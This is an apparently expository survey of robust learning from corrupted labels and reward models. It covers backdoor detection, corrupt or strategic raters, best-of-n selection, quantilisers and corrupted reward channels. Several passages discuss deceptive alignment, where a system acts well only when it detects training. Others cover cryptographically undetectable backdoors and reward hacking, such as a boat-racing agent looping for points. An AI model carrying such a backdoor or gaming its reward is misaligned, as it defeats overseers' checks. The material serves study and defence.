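The defender can draw batches of fresh inputs, label them with the suspect model, and train a new model on each batch. The suspect model acts as a rater with a corruption rate of at most ε. A batch of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one in five chance of containing a bad label, so most of the new models learn from clean data. If most of them disagree with the suspect model about the input being checked, the defender raises the alarm. With d = 10 and ε = one in 100,000, each batch has about 20,000 inputs, and the defence fails about 0.15% of the time. Christiano and colleagues prove that reliable detection is possible exactly when ε is far below 1/d.

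This result does not cover an attacker who chooses the trigger. Suppose each model in the class accepts exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could pick an original model that accepts only the trigger and a backdoored model that accepts only some other random input. In both versions of step 4, the defender would have a model that accepts one random input and a second, unrelated input. The defender could only guess, even though the VC dimension of this class is 1.

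The general defence can take exponential time, but it is fast for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. Some classes allow a quicker check. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and few uniformly random inputs follow a long path through a small tree. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a long path, so the defender can count the tests that the suspicious input goes through. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as a central open problem whether any natural class allows efficient defence but not efficient learning.

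Efficient defence is impossible for programs in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient defender can detect that it treats one input differently.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when they are missing. They point out that nothing makes the trigger random in that case. They also find learning-based defences unsatisfying, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. But a developer has her model's full training data and history, which the defender in the game lacks.

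### Backdoors that no test can find

A defender who has no suspicious input has to search the model itself. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company can make the model check each application for a digital signature hidden in small details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Anyone with the secret key can then alter an application slightly to get it approved. Without the key, no efficient test that only queries the model can find an input on which its output differs from that of an honestly trained model.

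With some simple networks, the company can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that the method uses. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can then tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with full access to its weights and training data.

A bank could still try to remove a backdoor that it cannot detect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and Shafer, 2024) gives methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. These methods assume nothing about the suspect model, but they do make assumptions about the true labels, such as that the labels nearly follow a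 function with a simple mathematical structure.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who controls only the labels cannot install these hidden backdoors, whose trigger rules are impossible to reconstruct. If training on labelled examples teaches a model when to misbehave, the same training can teach a defender's model to recognise those occasions. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution.

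Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one experiment, the trigger rule depended on the number in a single secret position. The attacker's models followed the rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In another, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models fit most of their training examples, but on new inputs both sides' models did no better than chance.

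The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. Kaneko also tested triggers that required several strings to appear together. The defender in these tests had to search the backdoored model for inputs likely to activate the backdoor, and reconstructed triggers with up to eight strings but usually failed with ten.

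## What do trusted labels and identified raters add?

The theorems so far assume that a developer doesn't know who gave each training label or which labels to trust. But she usually has records of which rater gave each grade, and she can check some answers carefully herself. If most raters are honest, knowing who gave each grade can let her reduce the error below the floor. A small number of labels she trusts may let her learn even when most raters are dishonest.

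### Corrupted raters and corrupted grades

Suppose the developer wants to estimate only the share of answers that are acceptable, which is actually 50%. She has 100 raters each grade 100 randomly chosen answers. An adversary who may change any 3% of the grades can turn three of each rater's rejections into approvals. This raises the recorded share to 53% without making any rater look unusual.

If the adversary instead controls three raters completely and has them approve everything, the recorded share rises to 51.5%. These raters are easy to spot, because honest raters' approval rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and theirs are ten standard deviations from the average. To blend in, they have to stay within about 10 points of the average, which moves the overall share by only 0.3 points.

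With n grades per rater, honest approval rates vary by order 1/√n, so corrupt raters who blend in can shift the estimate by order ε/√n instead of ε. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved in 2017 that a learner can limit its error to this order when the data take finitely many values, and that no learner can do better. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extended the result, up to a logarithmic factor, to any class of rules with a finite VC dimension, but its general method can take too long to run. For data with finitely many values, *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gave a fast algorithm and tested it on simulated data. With up to 49% of the batches corrupted, the algorithm was nearly as accurate as a method given the list of corrupted batches.

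### Learning from an honest majority

The learner of Konstantinov and colleagues, which can beat the error floor when the data come from separate sources, works in three steps:

1. For each pair of raters, find the rule in the class whose error on one rater's grades differs most from its error on the other's. This difference is the distance between the two raters.
2. Trust every rater who is within a set distance of at least half of the others.
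3. Pool the trusted raters' grades and choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them.

Honest raters pass the second step because they are in the majority and their samples resemble one another. A bad rater can pass too, but only if their sample resembles that of at least one honest rater. Every rule's error on the bad rater's grades is then close to its true error, so those grades do little harm.

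Let s(m) be the largest gap, over all rules in the class, between a rule's error on m clean grades and its true error. If the adversary controls a share ε of the raters, with ε below one half, the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by at most

2s(M) + 6ε·s(m),

where m is the number of grades per rater and M is the number of grades from all honest raters together. Both terms shrink to zero as each rater supplies more grades, even if the number of raters stays the same. The learner doesn't need to know ε.

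The table gives this bound for a million candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, with 3% of the raters corrupted and a 2% chance of failure.

| Raters | Grades per rater | Total grades | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 7.4% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1.2% |

With short queues, the guaranteed error rate is higher than the 6.3% that the minimum-disagreement learner achieves on a pooled million grades. With 10,000 grades per rater, it is far below the 6% floor, but at a minute per grade, each rater would have to work full-time for a month. AI judges can grade much faster, but several copies of one model aren't separate sources if an attacker who compromises the model controls them all.

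These figures apply when the adversary controls a fixed set of raters, such as three whose accounts hackers took over before grading began. A stronger adversary reads all the grades first and then chooses which three raters to corrupt. The same learner still works, but the proof must allow for all 161,700 ways to choose three raters out of 100. This raises the last figure in the table from 1.2% to 1.4%.

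### What pooling loses and extra raters cannot fix

The developer loses this advantage if she merges all the grades and trains an ordinary learner on them. Three bad raters can fill their queues with wrong grades for a single input x\* until both labels for x\* are equally common in the merged data. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learner that merges the data cannot guarantee an error below order ε/(1 − ε), however many grades it has, even when the bad raters are fixed in advance. If she keeps each rater's grades separate, these three stand out because they graded x\* far more often than anyone else.

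This attack works only if raters supply the inputs as well as the grades, as users do when they rate their own conversations. If the developer assigns answers to raters at random, a bad rater can only misgrade what he receives. The errors are then Massart noise, which has no error floor even in merged data.

When raters supply the inputs, hiring more of them without giving each one more answers to grade leaves some error. Suppose 10,000 raters grade 100 answers each, 300 of the raters are bad, and a rare input appears in the queues of about 150 honest raters. For each of those queues, a different bad rater submits a copy with only the verdict on the rare input reversed. The developer sees about 150 raters on each side and can't tell which side is honest. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that because of this attack, no learner can guarantee an error below ε/(8m), where ε is the fraction of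 bad raters and m is the number of answers each rater grades, however many raters there are. In this example the bound is only 0.004%, but all of that error falls on rare inputs, so a low average can hide a serious mistake.

The theorem also assumes that honest raters draw their answers from the same distribution and grade by the same standard. Random assignment satisfies the first condition but not the second. If honest sources differ, learning requires more examples even without an adversary. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies a learner that must find an accurate rule for each of k sources when the labels have bounded noise. The learner needs on the order of k/τ² examples, compared with 1/τ for a single source, unless it learns each source separately and gives up the benefit of sharing data.

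### When honest raters are a minority

Anyone who can open accounts freely may soon outnumber the honest raters. Once the reliable fraction α is one half or less, it is impossible to tell from the grades alone which raters to believe. For example, half the raters might follow the intended standard while the other half follow one that permits fabricated citations. The data would look the same if the second standard were the intended one.

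The learner can still narrow down the possibilities through list-decodable learning, which Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. It outputs a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be good. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that this is possible for many problems with high-dimensional data. Bad data that resemble the good data can shift an answer only slightly, and bad data that differ from them form their own clusters, each of which adds an answer to the list. For the mean of a distribution with variance at most σ² in every direction, the best answer on the list is within order σ/√α of the truth, up to logarithmic factors. With 10% honest data (α = 0.1), σ/√α is about three standard deviations.

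To choose from the list, the learner needs outside information. Charikar and colleagues propose semi-verified learning, in which the learner also receives a few data points that someone has verified. About ln L of them are enough to pick a good answer from a list of L, so a developer with 1,000 candidate reward models may need only a handful of trusted grades if the good candidate is clearly better than the rest. She could use the same grades to estimate ε. A semi-verified method can also produce such a list. If three verified points are enough to solve a problem and 10% of the data are honest, the learner can solve it once with each of about 1,000 random triples from the untrusted data. At least one triple is likely to be entirely honest, in which case the list of 1,000 answers contains a good one.

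Trusted labels can only select the best answer on the list, and on a short list even that one may be poor. If the honest points follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each of p coordinates, a list whose length is polynomial in 1/α cannot guarantee an error below order √ln(1/α). Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can achieve any error τ. The list needs about

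exp(ln²(1/α)/τ²)

answers, up to a constant in the exponent, and no shorter list will do. This length does not depend on p. If candidate means are far apart, each needs its own share α of the data, so there is room for only about 1/α of them. Candidates that are close together can share data, so many more of them fit.

About ln²(1/α)/τ⁴ trusted points are enough to choose from this list. If a quarter of the data are honest and τ is 0.5, the list has about 2,200 answers and the choice takes about 31 trusted points, ignoring constants. With 10,000 coordinates, estimating the mean from trusted points alone would take about 40,000. But the algorithm also needs an amount of untrusted data that grows exponentially with the length of the list. By the same rough count, this example would need about 10⁹⁴⁷ untrusted points, which is impossible. For τ = 0.1, the list would have more than 10⁸⁰ entries.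 The result shows that learning can require far fewer trusted points than theorists knew, but it does not yet show how a developer could use this in practice.

### Selecting the best answers

An earlier algorithm applies the same idea directly to raters. In Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, a manager wants to find the best items in a large collection. A developer might do this to select answers as demonstrations for training. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. If she wants the best tenth, the algorithm works as follows:

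1. The manager sends each rater a random selection of items, and the raters score them from 0 to 1.
2. She enters the scores in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, leaving most cells empty. Two raters may have no items in common, so she can't compare them directly.
3. A program fills a second table with a guess at each rater's favourite tenth of the items. It prefers items that the rater scored highly, but a penalty (the nuclear norm) discourages it from using many different patterns across the rows. Because reliable raters roughly agree, the program can give them similar rows and combine their information.
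4. After the raters have finished, the manager scores a random sample of items herself. She waits until then so that dishonest raters cannot react to her scores.
5. She checks how well each row's favourites do on her own scores and averages the αn best rows, where n is the number of raters.
6. For each item, this average is a number between 0 and 1. She rounds the numbers randomly to yes or no, which gives her final selection.

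The third step limits each row to a tenth of the items. Without this limit, a spammer who gave half the items the top score and the rest the lowest could gain more influence than an honest rater who liked only a few. The manager's own scores are necessary when α is below one half, because dishonest raters could otherwise mimic the reliable raters' scores with the items shuffled. At most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one, so she doesn't need many scores to tell which group to believe.

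Let β be the share of items the manager wants. For the selection's average quality to come within order τ of the best possible, each rater must score on the order of 1/(βα³τ⁴) items and the manager 1/(βτ²). If half the raters are reliable (α = 0.5), a tenth of the items are wanted (β = 0.1) and τ = 0.1, this is 800,000 items per rater and 1,000 for the manager, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Neither number grows with the number of raters, as long as the number of items grows only in proportion, so the manager would still score about 1,000 items with ten million raters and ten million items.

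The raters' share of the work is clearly unrealistic, and 10,000 items are far too few for the theorem to apply at these settings. Steinhardt and colleagues think their bound on the raters' share is probably not the best possible, but they show that the manager's share is close to the minimum when α is at most β.

The theorem also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors. If 101 raters with independent errors each judge an answer correctly 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all rely on the same AI system, which is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Adding raters does not help in that case, even if they are all honest.

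Besides being independent, the reliable raters must, on average, rank items roughly as the manager would. An answer with a convincing invented citation might fool each of them even if they work separately. Steinhardt and colleagues allow some raters to be harsher than others, and they allow frequent mistakes, but these mistakes weaken the guarantee. If reliable raters match a yes-or-no standard only 60% of the time, the upper bound on loss becomes three times as large. Restoring the original bound takes 81 times as many scores from each rater, because the number of scores grows with 1/τ⁴.

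### Using trusted labels to remove bad raters

A developer who wants a general rule, not just a selection of good items, can ask several raters about the same answer. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) studies a pool in which some raters always follow the target rule and the others behave arbitrarily. If 70% of raters are perfect, for example, a majority vote among enough of them gets every label right, but the number of votes needed per answer grows with the size of the training set. The paper's algorithm alternates between labelling and learning, so the average number of votes per answer stays constant and each rater needs to grade only one answer.

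It runs efficiently for every class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn from clean labels. That includes halfspaces, though Daniely gives evidence that a few bad labels can make them intractable to learn. The learner avoids that difficulty by using repeated votes to correct the labels before it fits a rule.

If only a minority of raters are perfect, the developer needs an expert to grade a few answers. Say 40% are perfect. They always agree with one another, so if more than 60% of the pool gives the same verdict, that side must include them and the verdict is right. If an answer splits the pool more evenly, each side has at least 40% of the raters. The developer has the expert grade that answer and removes every rater who got it wrong. At least two-thirds of the remaining raters are perfect, so she can rely on majority votes from then on.

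A single expert grade is therefore enough when 40% of the raters are perfect. Awasthi and colleagues need at most 2/α expert grades, where α is the fraction of raters who are perfect, so they need at most 20 if a tenth are. If dishonest raters grade divisive answers correctly to avoid detection, their votes produce the correct labels.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) extends this method to honest raters who sometimes make mistakes. The number of expert grades needed still doesn't grow with the size of the training set, but an honest rater's chance of error must be below α/16 on every input, or 1.25% if 80% of the raters are dishonest. Common misconceptions violate this condition. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

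If no rater is perfect but most are within τ of the target rule, Awasthi and colleagues can still identify all the good raters, provided the bad ones are at least 4τ away from it. Finding an accurate rule may remain hard, because the good raters might all make the same mistakes.

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that the fraction of raters who must be honest depends on how many items each rater judges. If each gives yes-or-no verdicts on r random items and the honest ones make no mistakes, any honest fraction above 1/2^r is enough, given a fixed number of trusted verdicts. With ten items per rater, that threshold is one honest rater in 1,024.

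Any set of r items has 2^r possible combinations of verdicts. Suppose more than 1/2^r of the raters are honest. They all give the correct combination, so it makes up more than 1/2^r of the answers for that set, whatever the other raters do. At least one other combination must make up less than 1/2^r, and the developer can rule it out. Doing this for every set of r items leaves only a few substantially different possibilities, and the developer uses the trusted verdicts to choose one. If exactly 1/2^r of the raters are honest, the dishonest raters can make all combinations equally common, and the data contain no information.

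The method works only if the developer knows which verdicts came from the same rater. It also needs on the order of nʳ raters, where n is the number of items and r is the number of verdicts each rater gives. For 1,000 items, that is about a million raters if each gives two verdicts, and 10³⁰ if each gives ten.

### Raters with goals of their own

Splitting raters into honest and dishonest ones is less helpful if every rater can gain by misreporting, because the corrupted fraction may then be the whole pool. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), ordinary preference training can create such incentives because it implicitly combines preferences much like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its rank.

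*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who try to steer the final policy towards their own preferences. The developer wants the policy that gives the raters the highest average benefit, so there is no single clean label for each answer. In an example adapted from the paper, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on accuracy. With honest reports, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so training favours A. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as he likes brevity, A's total drops to 0.5 and training favours B. He gains 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5.

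A single strategic rater can provably make the policy from one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. With k raters, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof of this limit uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

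Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit with additional assumptions. They estimate how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, take the median weight for each feature, and choose the policy with the best worst-case value given the uncertainty in the estimates. An extreme report moves a median very little, so a rater gains little by exaggerating. With p features and n comparisons per rater, the possible gain is of order √(p/n), multiplied by a factor that is large if the comparisons don't cover the policies that misreporting could produce.

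The resulting policy is worse than the best one by order √(p/k) + k√(p/n), with the second term again multiplied by a coverage factor. With k = 100 raters and p = 10 features, the second term is below 1 only if the number of comparisons per rater, n, exceeds 100,000, ignoring constants and the coverage factor. The method also requires that the policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. Real features are often linked, as when a more complete answer is also longer.

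Honest reporting is easier to encourage when reports can later be checked against the truth. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation service that asks drivers whether a road is congested and later checks their reports against road sensors. The service fine-tunes a language model on a weighted average of the reports and adjusts each driver's weight according to past accuracy. They prove that this makes honest reporting the best strategy, and that over T rounds the total extra loss compared with relying on the most accurate driver grows only like √T. Ignoring constants, the average extra loss per round is about 1% after 10,000 rounds. But taking the median report can leave an average extra loss that never shrinks, even if everyone is honest, because the median gives no extra weight to the most accurate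 driver.

The service in this model learns the truth about every question after a delay. Semi-verified learning provides only a handful of trusted labels, and a developer whose raters judge legal arguments or long pieces of code has no equivalent of a road sensor to check them against. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests an easier check for users whom nobody has vetted. The developer shows each user answers from two models, one of which she knows to be better overall, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. Since the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer, one choice reveals little about a user. The check also can't detect users' misjudgements if the developer made the same ones when she decided which model was better.

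## What happens when a policy is optimised against what was learned from the labels?

All the error bounds so far apply to fresh inputs from D, the distribution on which the developer collected her labels. But she built the reward model to train the policy, and training changes the policy's answers. It makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

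The direction of a reward model's mistake therefore matters. Optimisation makes a bad answer more common if the model overrates it. A good answer that the model underrates becomes rarer, but other good answers can take its place.

### How far mistakes can spread

Let ε be the probability that the old policy writes an answer the reward model gets wrong. This equals the corruption rate if the reward model has learned the adversary's false labels and makes no other mistakes. The density ratio C is the most by which the new policy multiplies the probability of any output. Each mistaken output is therefore at most C times as likely as before, and adding up over all of them gives

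Pr[mistake under the new policy] ≤ C × Pr[mistake under the old policy] = Cε.

When ε is 3%, a policy with C = 2 encounters mistakes at most 6% of the time, and one with C = 10 at most 30% of the time. Above about C = 33, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A developer who relies on the minimum-disagreement guarantee has to allow for an error of 2ε, so her bound is 2Cε, which reaches 100% at about C = 17.

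For long answers, C can be enormous. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training makes each of 500 tokens 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 5 × 10²⁰ times as likely. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, remark that a fixed limit on the ratio is unlikely to hold for good policies that write long answers, unless the reward is binary (right or wrong).

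Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a milder quantity, the average density ratio over the new policy's outputs. If this average is A, the chance of a mistake is at most √(Aε), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With A = 10 and ε = 1%, this limit is 32%, compared with 10% if the ratio never exceeds 10.

### Choosing the best of n outputs

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to draw n outputs from an unchanged language model and return the one with the highest score. An output can be returned only if it is among the n drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability on a single draw, so C is at most n.

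Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, but the reward model scores them above all others. The method then returns a bad output whenever at least one of the n outputs it draws is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Share of outputs that are bad but score highest | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

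An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. If 1% of outputs are bad, and the reward model ranks these worst outputs highest but orders all the others perfectly, it still puts about 98% of random pairs in the right order. When the model picks its favourite of 10 outputs, that pick is better than a single random output 82% of the time. With 100 outputs to choose from, this falls to 37%, which is worse than picking at random, and with 1,000 the pick is almost never better.

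Huang and colleagues observed this rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n grew, the accuracy of the selected answers improved and then declined, while their reward model scores kept rising.

How much this counts against the method depends on how one measures success. Huang and colleagues measure the average true score and prove that choosing the best of n, with n set well, is optimal if C is bounded but falls short if only the average ratio is. Sriraman and Block measure the win rate against another output, arguing that developers usually have comparisons and no true scores. They prove that the method is then optimal under weaker conditions, again with the right n. In the example, the right n is about 10, but it would be about 100 if only 0.01% of outputs were bad. A developer who doesn't know how common the overrated outputs are can't work out the right n from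 the scores.

Both papers offer variants that do not get worse as n grows. These variants penalise selecting outputs that were unlikely to begin with, which limits how far selection can shift the distribution. Sriraman and Block prove that the earlier variant can have a far worse win rate than theirs. They also note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the plain method with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the earlier variant or needed fewer samples.

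### Low error can still mean a large loss

A developer may be able to avoid all this with a sufficiently accurate reward model, depending on how far the best policy is from the old one.

Suppose a language model writes a certain kind of answer once in 400 attempts. The true score of these answers is either always 1 or always 0, and all other answers have a true score of 0.5. A reward model that gives every answer 0.5 has a root-mean-square error of only 0.025 under the old policy in either case. If the true score is 1, the best policy always writes this kind of answer, and a policy that never does scores 0.5 less. If the true score is 0, a policy that always writes it scores 0.5 less than the best policy. The reward model is the same in both cases, so any policy the developer picks will score at least 0.25 below the best policy in one of them, which is ten times the error she measured.

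This loss is the regret, the difference in average true score between a policy and a better comparison policy. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of the example. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is s, then for any method of choosing outputs there is a case where the regret is at least s√A/4, compared with some policy whose average density ratio is at most A. With scores between 0 and 1, s = 0.05 and A = 100, this bound is 0.125. The result holds for any A of 16 or more that some policy can reach, however much computation the method uses.

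### Learning a policy from corrupted comparisons

These results take the reward model's errors as given. Other theorists start from the corrupted labels and bound the loss of the final policy. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to do so for a fixed dataset of comparisons. In its setting, raters compare two sequences of actions, their preferences follow the usual logistic formula, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The paper calls its corruption model Huber contamination, but it is actually nasty noise, because the attacker sees the data before corrupting it.

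The basic method has three steps:

1. Filter out comparisons whose features are outliers, much as one does when estimating a mean.
2. Find the reward weights that best explain 97% of the remaining comparisons (if ε is 3%). The algorithm alternates between picking the comparisons that the current weights explain best and refitting the weights to them.
3. Train a policy on the estimated rewards with a method that also tolerates corrupted data.

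How well this optimisation works depends on coverage, meaning how thoroughly the data sample the features that matter. If a fabricated citation decides only 2% of comparisons, an adversary who can corrupt 3% of the labels can reverse them all, and the policy then starts adding such citations everywhere. Uniform coverage rules this out by requiring the comparisons to vary enough along every combination of features. The theorem requires the measure of that variation to be at least 5ε.

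Uniform coverage is a strong assumption, so Mandal and colleagues also consider data that cover only the features a good target policy uses. Several reward functions may then fit the comparisons almost equally well. The learner keeps all of them and looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one, an approach called pessimism. If the data don't show whether fabricated citations are good or bad, a pessimistic learner has no reason to add them.

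| What the data cover | How the loss grows with ε | At ε = 3% | At ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | ε × e^√ln(1/ε), which is nearly linear for tiny ε | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| The directions that the target policy uses | ε^(1/4) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a further limit on how far the target policy's average features lie from the data | √ε | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The figures leave out all other factors, so they show only how the loss changes with ε. At 3%, the "nearly linear" rate is no better than the square root, and it becomes better only at much lower corruption rates. The omitted factors can be large. Under uniform coverage, the bound contains the cube of the number of steps in a task, so in long tasks, taking ten times as many steps can make the bound a thousand times larger. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left the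 fine-tuning of language models to future work.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the approach to several agents with different preferences. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and the loss is the sum of what each agent could still gain by such a change. Under uniform coverage, this loss is again nearly linear in ε. It is of order √ε if the data cover an equilibrium and every change a single agent could make to it. The data must cover these changes so that the learner can tell whether any agent would gain from one. The algorithms for both cases take an impractical amount of computation. A faster algorithm achieves the √ε rate for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices.

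### Corruption that continues during training

In online learning, the policy keeps changing and raters keep judging its latest outputs. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives one comparison per round, always against the same reference output. An adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and may flip at most F labels over K rounds. With p features, the total regret over all rounds is of order

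p√K + pF,

leaving out logarithmic factors and a constant that measures how strongly preferences respond to quality.

With 10 features, 10,000 rounds and 300 flips, ordinary noise contributes about 0.1 to the average regret per round and the flips contribute about 0.3. If the adversary makes no further flips, the average falls to about 0.013 after a million rounds. If it keeps flipping 3% of labels, the contribution from flips stays at 0.3 however long training lasts.

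The method gives less weight to comparisons whose features the learner has rarely seen, since a false label does the most damage there. It sets the weight before the label arrives, so the adversary cannot influence it by flipping that label. Ni and Lai focus mainly on rare bad outcomes, and measure the average result over the worst fraction of cases. For the worst 5%, the damage from flips grows 20-fold, while the damage from ordinary noise grows only about 4.5-fold.

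In simulations of a small two-step task, where an adversary made 20 flips in 6,000 rounds, the method's total regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 when it was given a correct model of how actions affect outcomes. A version without the weights had about twice as much regret. A third learner, which made no allowance for corruption, sometimes had lower regret than either. But when the adversary made more flips, its confidence region often failed to contain the true reward, and with 80 flips this happened in every trial.

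More raters reduce only part of the loss. In Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, M sources judge every comparison, and each source's probability of preferring an output may differ from the ideal probability. Over K rounds, these differences add up to at most ω for any one source. The best achievable regret is of order √(K/M) + ω. Over 10,000 rounds, going from one source to 100 lowers the first term from 100 to 10. If every source is off by three percentage points in every round, ω is 300, and adding sources does not lower it because all of them may be wrong in the same direction. A majority of honest raters avoids this limit only because their grades are right on average.

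Pooling the labels without weighting them can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where a standard learner that treats the pooled labels as unbiased has regret of order ω√K over K rounds. With ω = 10 and K = 10,000, that is 1,000, compared with about 110 for their weighted method with a single source.

Both online results assume a limit on total corruption, fixed in advance, that holds whatever the policy does. That is demanding when a policy can move towards the raters' mistakes. Suppose raters misjudge fabricated citations by 40 percentage points on average. While 2% of answers contain one, this adds about 0.008 to ω in each round. If every answer comes to contain one, it adds 0.4 per round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. The theorem still holds, but its bound is so large that it offers almost no protection.

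### When the reward signal itself is corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this movement towards mistakes directly. An agent moves among states, each with a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. The two rewards are equal in most states but differ in corrupt ones. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The observed reward on that loop is high, and the true reward is zero.

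If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee good performance. Every possible world has a mirror world with the same observed rewards, but in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r. The agent behaves the same way in both because it observes the same things, so its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

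This problem can remain even when few states are corrupt. Suppose at most two of 100 states are corrupt, the agent can go to any state and stay there, and a random state is worth at least 0.5 on average. An agent that maximises observed reward can still end up with a regret of 0.99 per step, because the one state that looks best may be corrupt. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly, because it also settles on the state that seems best and cannot observe anything that would reveal that the state is corrupt.

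In the standard setup, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupt state's high reward against. If it can also get information about that reward from other states, it can compare the observations. With at most q corrupt states, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it observes from one trusted state or from more than 2q states, since in the second case most of the observations must be correct. A librarian who checks a citation against a catalogue provides this kind of independent information, while a rater who sees only the answer does not.

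### Limiting the optimisation

Without a second source, the agent can still protect itself by optimising less. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random among the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best.

Let ε now be the share of corrupt states, and suppose the agent picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least t. If at least a share 1 − t of the states qualify, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most ε/(1 − t). The average true reward is therefore at least

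t × (1 − ε/(1 − t)).

The best threshold is t = 1 − √ε, which gives a regret of at most 1 − (1 − √ε)². This bound is 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 at 1% and 0.32 at 3%.

The density-ratio bound applies here too. At ε = 0.1%, the agent picks from as little as the top 3.2% of states, so it is at most about 32 times as likely to pick any given state as it would be if it chose uniformly at random from all states. Its chance of picking a corrupt state is therefore at most 32 × 0.1%, or 3.2%.

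A developer can apply the same idea to a language model by drawing 100 outputs and picking one at random from the ten highest-scoring. This keeps C at 10 or below. If 1% of outputs are bad but score highest, she gets a bad one at most 10% of the time, compared with 63% if she always takes the top score. Drawing 1,000 outputs and picking from the top 100 gives the same limit. Under the same assumptions as before, an output selected this way from such a large draw beats a random one about 86% of the time, slightly more often than the best of 10 does.

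Other forms of randomness may not help. An agent that usually takes the apparent best action and occasionally acts at random can still spend nearly all its time in a corrupt state, especially if many actions lead there. For tasks where the agent has to keep moving between states, Everitt and colleagues define a general quantiliser but call it unsuitable for practical use because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy. A limit of 10% is also too weak if a single bad output could be catastrophic.

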